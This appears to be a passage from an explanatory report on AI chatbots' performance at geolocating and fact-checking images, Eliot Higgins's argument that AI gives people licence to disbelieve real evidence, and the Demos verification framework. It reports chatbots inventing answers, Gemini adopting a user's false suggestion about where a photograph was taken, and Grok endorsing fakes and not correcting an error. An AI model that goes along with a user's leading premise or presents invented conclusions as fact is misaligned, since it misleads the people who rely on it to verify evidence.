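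In 2023 Bellingcat found that the chatbots Bing and Bard could not reliably work out where a picture was taken. Two years later its researchers ran 500 tests of chatbots on 25 of their own holiday photographs, and OpenAI's o4-mini-high beat Google Lens, a standard tool for locating pictures. They repeated the trial in August 2025 with 24 models and 20 of the photographs, scoring each answer from 0 to 10.

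Bellingcat's Foeke Postma reported in GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* that Google's AI Mode came first. It was the only model to identify the Dutch beach town of Noordwijk from a hotel and a Ferris wheel behind the dunes. OpenAI's newer GPT-5 did worse than o4-mini-high and put the beach in France. Grok 4 scored slightly better than Grok 3, but below older Gemini and GPT models. Most of the models gave an invented answer at some point. All the models tested are now more than a year old, so the ranking is out of date.

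Bellingcat's test used genuine photographs, so it could not show whether a chatbot would notice a fake. Witness tested this separately and found that ChatGPT offered possible coordinates for an AI-generated "CCTV" video of the Gaza border, and that both ChatGPT and Gemini accepted a fake picture of Times Square as real. Gemini correctly identified a photograph of a missile strike in Kyiv when the question was neutral, but placed it in Los Angeles when the user suggested it showed the fires there.

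Witness also used AI to depict a burned-out shopping centre in Kut, Iraq, as intact, and stamped the picture with a date three months after the fire. Gemini cited the shadows as support for the false time and mentioned the fire only when asked whether the building still looked like that.

A chatbot can still supply leads. Columbia Journalism Review reported in 2025 that chatbots were better at finding a photograph's location than its date or its photographer, and that one wrong conclusion often led to others. An investigator can check a suggested location against a map.

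### Is Grok right when people ask whether a post is true?

Grok, made by Musk's company xAI, is built into X. In March 2025 X began letting any user tag Grok under a post and ask whether the post was true. Grok replies in public, typically within seconds.

DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examines Grok's accuracy in wartime. DFRLab, the Digital Forensic Research Lab, is part of the Atlantic Council, where Higgins was once a fellow. The lab's researchers collected about 450,000 of Grok's posts in English, Arabic and Spanish from 12 to 15 June 2025, and used an OpenAI model to pick out the nearly 130,000 related to the conflict between Israel and Iran. Almost half of the conflict-related posts concerned misinformation and verification.

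The researchers examined one AI-generated video of a wrecked airport, supposedly in Tel Aviv, which had more than 6.8 million views. Users tagged Grok about it 353 times and got 312 replies. Some replies from the same minute contradicted each other, and others cited text that was not in the video. Before a Community Note appeared under the post, 31 per cent of Grok's replies described the damage to Tel Aviv's airport as real. Grok began citing the note within a minute of its first known appearance, and its replies became more accurate, although some still called the footage real.

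The 31 per cent applies only to that one video, because the researchers did not grade all 130,000 posts. They also found that Grok handled one false claim consistently. In more than 170 replies, it said it could not verify that an Iranian general was an Israeli asset living safely in Israel. But it gave conflicting answers about whether two accounts with paid blue ticks belonged to the Iranian state.

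Similar errors recurred in 2026. On 5 March, days into the US and Israeli war with Iran, Musk urged people to use Grok to "fact check and ask questions about any post". According to RTÉ's *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking*, Grok misidentified a real video of burning drainage canals in Tehran as footage of a 2017 wildfire in California, and did not correct the answer when X's head of product told it to. Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* reports that Grok also said footage of a fire in Glasgow showed Tel Aviv, and repeatedly called a genuine photograph of the fire AI-generated when someone asked about it.

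Other chatbots make mistakes too. In February 2026 Full Fact began asking Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models about claims it was about to debunk, and recorded 39 major errors in five months. It did not say how many answers were correct, so the error rate is unknown. OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used a developer channel and links to posts instead of the image files, and Google said the Gemini models were out of date. Newer consumer versions may well do better. In September, ChatGPT and Gemini rejected an altered photograph from Trump's White House dinner for Xi Jinping, while Grok repeatedly called it authentic, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Defends a Fake State Dinner Photo as Real* (2026).

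Grok does better in larger samples. Renault, Mosleh and Rand, in *@Grok Is This True?* (2026), studied about 1.67 million requests to Grok and Perplexity, another AI tool on X. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5 per cent of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64 per cent of the time. A later version of the paper, using 188 posts, put the figures at 57.9 and 59.3 per cent. The narrow gap reflects disagreement among professionals as much as Grok's ability.

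In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) examined 47,899 requests from January and February 2026 and used Perplexity's model to recheck a sample of Grok's verdicts. Where Perplexity's model could reach a conclusion, its verdicts matched 84 per cent of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80 per cent of its "false" ones. That is encouraging, though two chatbots that search the same web can make the same mistake.

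The favourable figures may have little bearing on pictures, because only 5 per cent of the answered requests in Wack and Warren's data asked whether an image or video was authentic, while about 90 per cent concerned factual claims. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Who gets Grokked the most?*, accepts that Grok may be right more often than wrong at scale, but strongly advises against relying on it for breaking news and images of conflict.

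Grok does better when people have already done the checking. ASL19, which runs the Persian-language fact-checker Factnameh, reports in *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) that Grok had mentioned Factnameh 560 times by 8 April 2026, mostly after the Iran war began. ASL19 also found that Grok repeatedly used Factnameh's work to confirm footage of a missile strike on a girls' school in Minab. Yet RTÉ describes a reply attributing footage from the same school to a 2021 attack in Kabul. ASL19 counted only replies that cited Factnameh, so its figures do not show how often Grok answered without such help.

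Most users cannot easily see what an answer is based on. Only 30 per cent of Grok's answers in Wack and Warren's sample named or linked to a source. Human corrections are also scarce, with Community Notes displayed on just 3.3 per cent of the posts that people asked about.

Grok may be reducing the number of Community Notes. Indicator describes research by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who used three months of earlier data to project how many notes contributors would have written and rated without Grok. In the three months after Grok's launch, contributors wrote and rated fewer than projected. If Grok caused the shortfall, it is reducing the supply of notes like the one that improved its answers about the airport video.

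## Why does Higgins worry more about disbelief in real images?

Higgins thinks AI does the most harm by giving people an excuse to reject real evidence. His best-known statement of this view is in a *Wired* interview, Subramanian's *The Forensic Empire of Eliot Higgins* (2024). In a passage reprinted by Nieman Lab, he said AI is really "giving people permission to not believe stuff that is true", whereas many people expect it to make the public believe false things. Someone who dislikes a picture can dismiss it by saying that AI can now generate anything, even an entire war zone.

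Higgins made the point again in a Dutch interview in 2026. The news aggregator PulseAugur translates the interview's headline as "The danger of AI is that people no longer believe real images" in *Bellingcat founder warns AI erodes trust in real images*.

The two statements make slightly different claims. An excuse is useful even to someone who knows the picture is real, whereas a loss of belief is sincere and can affect people who have nothing to hide. Evidence for one claim does not automatically support the other.

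### The liar's dividend

The American law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" in their 2019 article *Deep Fakes*. It means the advantage people gain by dismissing real evidence as fake once the public knows that convincing fakes exist. Chesney and Citron noted that the better educators do at warning people about fakes, the more plausible a liar's denial becomes.

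*The Liar's Dividend*, a 2024 paper by Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno in the *American Political Science Review*, used five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults to test whether the dividend is real. Participants saw reports of real political scandals, and some then saw an invented response in which the politician dismissed the story as misinformation. One version of the response suggested that nobody can tell what is true any more, while another blamed the politician's opponents and called on supporters to rally round.

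Both versions raised support for the politician, including among people outside the politician's party, and worked better than an apology or silence. This held for written reports, but the denials were largely ineffective when participants saw video of the scandal. Claims of fakery did not lower people's general trust in the media.

The excuse can work, but the experiments found little sign that it works with video, the medium Higgins is especially worried about. The study came out before the realistic video generators of 2025, and people may since have become more willing to doubt a clip, though only a repeat of the experiment could show that. The researchers measured support for politicians, and people may respond differently to footage of a war.

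### A photograph from the Gaza war

On 12 October 2023, five days after Hamas attacked Israel, the Israeli prime minister's office posted photographs on X of the bodies of babies that it said Hamas had killed and burned. Users ran one of the pictures through AI or Not, the detector that Bellingcat tested in 2023, and circulated the result, which labelled the image AI-generated. Some people shared another version, with a puppy in place of the body, and claimed it was the original.

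Hany Farid, a specialist in image forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, examined the photograph and found no sign that AI had generated it. He told the technology site 404 Media that the structure and shadows were consistent and that the Picture lacked the usual flaws of generated images. His analysis could not establish who had killed the child or how.

The case fits Higgins's argument well, since people disbelieved a real photograph and an AI detector gave them grounds for doing so. It is less clear how many people changed their minds because of the detector, since many who shared its verdict may already have distrusted the Israeli government and would have rejected the picture anyway.

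AI fakes of the war circulated in those first weeks, but the *New York Times* reported that month that researchers had found relatively few, and even fewer that were convincing. Old footage from other wars and video game clips, posted with new captions, were a more familiar problem. The researchers were describing what they had seen while monitoring social media and had not measured what proportion of images were fake.

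Media@LSE (2025) gives proportions for elections, but not for the war. Its researchers collected misleading pictures and videos from social media feeds in four countries. Cropped, edited or mislabelled material was more common than AI-generated content in Belgium, France and the UK, but AI content was the majority in the United States. Researchers' feeds are not a random sample, but the American result is a reason not to assume that AI fakes will stay rare.

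### How distrust becomes a community

Higgins was thinking about why people reject evidence well before image generators existed. Bellingcat's findings on Syria and MH17 met determined opposition from what he calls counterfactual communities, online groups that hold to an alternative account of events and find new answers when old ones fail. In *The Era of the Algorithm*, an essay for the Swiss magazine *Schweizer Monat*, he puts QAnon and the Flat Earth movement in the same category.

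Such groups often begin with an ordinary cause and a sense of betrayal. Some people who denied that the Syrian government had used chemical weapons came from the movement against the 2003 invasion of Iraq. They believed that the media had helped sell that war with stories about weapons of mass destruction, so reports of sarin and chlorine attacks in Syria sounded to them like the same trick. Higgins accepts that such feelings may be justified. In *America's Slide Toward Simulated Democracy with Eliot Higgins* (2025), an episode of *The Atlantic*'s podcast Galaxy Brain, he said that the "clear lies" told before the Iraq war had made him give up on politics for several years.

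Many people feel betrayed without becoming conspiracy theorists. In Higgins's account, the people who do become conspiracy theorists are those whose betrayal comes to define their whole view of the world, until they see a good side and an evil one in every complicated question.

Search engine and social media algorithms then recommend material similar to what a person has already looked at, because that keeps people engaged. Higgins and the Nottingham academic Natalie Martin write in their 2025 article *How to protect democracies from falsehoods?* that these recommendations lead a doubtful person towards more extreme versions of the same story. The person also meets others who feel betrayed, which confirms the suspicion.

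By then, leaving is hard. Higgins pointed out on Galaxy Brain that someone with extreme views may have fallen out with family and colleagues while being treated as a hero online. Changing sides would mean admitting that the despised outsiders were right. He compared the result to "virtual cults" that need no leader, since an algorithm can supply the material that makes members feel special.

Higgins has argued with such groups for more than a decade, and his description is plausible. It is less useful for measuring the effect of algorithms, because he gives no figures for how many doubtful people follow this path or how many would have found such a group without a recommendation.

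### From online groups to government

Higgins uses the term disordered discourse for public debate in which manufactured narratives take hold and correction stops working. He told Democracy for Sale in *How algorithms are breaking democracy* that, besides spreading false stories, it works by "destabilising how people know what they know", chiefly through the systematic use of doubt. Claiming that a real picture is AI-generated fits this theory, because the person making the claim only has to make the picture seem uncertain and does not have to prove another version of events.

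The last stage is institutional capture, which SASIG's talk announcement, *Demanufacturing consent* (2025), describes as distorted beliefs becoming part of government, law and the media. Higgins's main example is the second Trump administration. On Galaxy Brain he called the MAGA movement a coalition of groups that share little except a distrust of institutions. He linked Robert F. Kennedy Jr. to alternative health, Tulsi Gabbard to hostility to NATO and denial of chemical attacks, and Kash Patel to "Pizzagate", a false story about a child-abuse ring.

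Higgins argued that once such people are in office, they look for problems that do not exist. They cannot solve these problems, so they blame outsiders and become more extreme. He said in November 2025 that this process was still at an early stage, so his argument is as much a prediction as a finding.

### The VDA framework

Higgins and Martin developed these ideas into a general account of democracy in *Verification, deliberation, accountability*, a guest report that the British think tank Demos published on 22 October 2025. They argue that democracy needs three functions that citizens can see working and can trust: verification, or establishing what is true; deliberation, or debating in good faith what to do about it; and accountability, or holding the powerful to agreed standards. The order matters because people cannot usefully debate facts they have not established, or hold anyone responsible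 on the basis of false claims.

Higgins told Galaxy Brain that newspapers, parliaments and courts did most of this work in the twentieth century, with mixed success. Movements such as feminism and civil rights pushed these institutions to change. He calls such movements counterpublics and thinks a democracy cannot develop without them. Now anyone who shares a post also distributes news, and attention is scarcer than information.

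Each function can exist in three forms. The descriptions below follow Demos (2025), and the examples are ones Higgins gave on Galaxy Brain.

| Form | What happens | Higgins's example |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial | People test claims, voices are heard and power has limits | Bellingcat itself, which publishes evidence and gives volunteers a place to discuss it |
| Performative, or hollow | Institutions go through the motions | Debate videos that set one person against 20, made for clips and not to change minds |
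| Simulated, or disordered | Democracy appears to work, but the substance is inverted | Turkey and Hungary, where he said in 2025 that people still voted but the system favoured the autocrats |

Higgins said the United States was "very far into disordered". He also said that no democracy fully achieves the three functions, so the substantial form is an ideal that countries come closer to or further from.

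### The shooting of Alex Pretti

The killing of Alex Pretti in Minneapolis, three months after the report came out, was a difficult test of the framework. Border Patrol officers shot Pretti, a 37-year-old intensive-care nurse, on 24 January 2026.

The Department of Homeland Security said Pretti had approached officers with a 9 mm handgun and that they fired in self-defence. Video showed him holding a phone before the shooting (Briceño, 2026, *Social media users spread AI-manipulated image of Alex Pretti holding gun*). Bellingcat's initial analysis found that agents had disarmed him before the first shot (MEXC, 2026, *Victim disarmed 'before first shot was fired' in latest agent-involved killing*). Two days after the killing, the government still had not produced evidence for its early statements that Pretti had attacked officers (Ramirez Uribe, 2026, *Trump officials’ statements about Alex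 Pretti’s fatal shooting by Border Patrol agents*).

In the framework's terms, the official account looks like simulated verification, since it had the form of a finding without the evidence. The bystanders' videos made substantial verification possible, and people acted on them. *Videos of deadly Minneapolis shooting of Alex Pretti contradict Trump administration statements* (Mustian and Biesecker, 2026) reports that police leaders expressed alarm and experts on the use of force criticised the official justification. The Ringer (2026) reported that the administration sidelined Gregory Bovino, who had led the operation, and began to back down, at least partly, in Minnesota.

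It is harder to decide whether this was accountability. Moving one official aside could be a real consequence or just a show of one, depending on what happens afterwards to the officers and to those who gave the false account.

AI played a smaller and messier part. Someone used Google's Gemini to alter an image so that Pretti appeared to hold a gun. Full Fact found that a widely shared picture of the shooting was a genuine video still enhanced with AI, which had removed an agent's head. Then a second video of Pretti, filmed on 13 January, appeared. Some of his sympathisers suggested it was AI-generated, although several sources verified it as genuine, according to WWC Echo's *Why Do Some People Care About That Second Alex Pretti Video?*.

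People who had rightly believed the first set of videos disbelieved the second video, which is a clear case of the problem Higgins describes. But the case also counts against a gloomy reading of his argument, because footage from several bystanders discredited the government's account within days, even though fakes were circulating and everyone knew that AI could make more.

### Is AI a cause or an accelerant?

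In Higgins's theory, AI-generated content accelerates a problem that already existed. The communities that denied the Syrian chemical attacks formed without it, and on Galaxy Brain he blamed recommendation algorithms, economic disappointment and the loss of places such as union halls where people used to meet. Higgins and Martin wrote that smartphones had already sped up the spread of false information and that AI "might" speed it up further, but that AI was already helping bad actors produce more content faster. The RSA (2026), announcing an event with Higgins, described a surge of falsehoods, including deepfakes, as "turbo-charging a deeper collapse".

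Recommendation systems use machine learning, so AI in a broad sense is also among the causes. But when Higgins talks about the danger of AI, he means tools that make pictures, video and sound.

Some researchers doubt that these tools even make existing misinformation much worse. Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in 2023 that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. They reasoned that false stories were already plentiful and had limited effect because few people wanted them, so a larger supply would change little. Higgins's own Trump pictures are consistent with this argument, since they reached millions of people but seem to have fooled few.

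Higgins can accept most of this, because his argument does not require fakes to persuade anyone. The rest of the objection is harder for him to answer. If people mostly believe what suits them, they will also reject what doesn't, and "it's AI" may only be the latest way of doing so. Someone who called the image of the burned infant a fake in 2023 might have called it staged in 2013. To show that AI adds to disbelief, a researcher has to compare people who have the excuse with people who do not. The Schiff experiments made this comparison for politicians' denials and found an effect for text but little for video.

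The framework is harder still to test. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, notes that there is no agreed way to measure even the effects of foreign states' disinformation on the UK, which is a much narrower problem. Asked about the scale of disordered discourse, Higgins said it is "best measured in the effects it has in society". But he attributes those effects to several causes at once, so measuring them would not show how much each cause contributes. He also treated encouraging American election results in 2025 as one swing of a pendulum. If good results count only as interruptions in a decline that bad results confirm, no election can be evidence against the framework. For now it works better as a set of questions to ask about an event than as a scale for rating countries.

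### Teaching young people to investigate

Higgins's remedy is to teach people, above all the young, to check things for themselves. "If anyone with a smartphone can publish, they should also be able to verify," he and Martin wrote. They want the British government to back lessons in open-source investigation in schools, colleges and universities. Pupils could look into local issues, rather than do advanced Bellingcat-style work, and publish what they find in student newsletters or temporary newsrooms.

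Some of this has begun. Bellingcat has worked with The Student View, a British organisation, to teach 16- to 18-year-olds to investigate matters that affect them. At Utrecht University, students in a lab set up in 2023 have investigated attacks on journalists covering protests. Higgins and Martin also announced an undergraduate module at Nottingham for autumn 2025. Education is the first of eight "tracks" of action in the Demos report. The others include support for investigators and ways to turn their findings into changes in law and policy. Belshaw lists all eight in *The Arc of Democracy*.

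Higgins prefers this to debunking, which he compared to whack-a-mole in the title of his Prospect podcast episode. Fact-checks by mainstream news organisations often fail to reach people on social media, and those who distrust the establishment regard them as partisan. He thinks friends and family have a better chance than any journalist of getting through to someone already deep in a conspiracy theory. He and Martin also consider regulation difficult because it raises questions about free speech. He said on Galaxy Brain that he doubted American legislators had any interest in restraining the platforms' algorithms.

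Higgins's best evidence is from Ukraine. Before and during Russia's build-up to the 2022 invasion, an online community that had formed around MH17 tracked troop movements through Russian TikTok videos. When pro-Russian channels began to accuse Ukraine of crimes, the community's members often debunked the supporting material in less than an hour. These volunteers had up to eight years' practice, so a class of teenagers may not do as well. Higgins and Martin cite no trial comparing pupils who took such lessons with pupils who did not.

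Lessons about fakery could also teach pupils to doubt everything, which is the problem Chesney and Citron identified. Conspiracy theorists already tell one another to do their own research. Higgins and Martin answer that they want news consumers to be "sceptical (but not cynical)". The method supports that distinction to some extent, since a pupil who geolocates a video learns to confirm that it is real as well as to expose a fake. Higgins said conspiracy theorists' research goes wrong because they rule out in advance sources that contradict their beliefs.

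Critics on the right object that the lessons would be propaganda, either against them or for the government. Higgins told Galaxy Brain that this complaint comes from people who hear about the programmes, not from the schools that run them, and that Bellingcat teaches skills, not opinions. His political examples leave him open to the charge, since his main example of a captured government is Trump's. But his account of counterfactual communities started with opponents of the Iraq war, many of them on the left, and he has also criticised Britain's Labour government.

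The worry about censorship applies more to the rest of the Demos plan, which would embed "epistemic standards" in the structures of government. Somebody would have to set those standards, and a government could use them against its critics. Higgins replies that the network he wants must be decentralised, because people stop trusting it once it seems to belong to someone. FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, similarly argues for many overlapping checks with no single institution in charge, least of all the state. It contrasts Minneapolis, where video spread faster than the official story, with Paris in 1961, where the state could suppress evidence and wait for public attention to fade.
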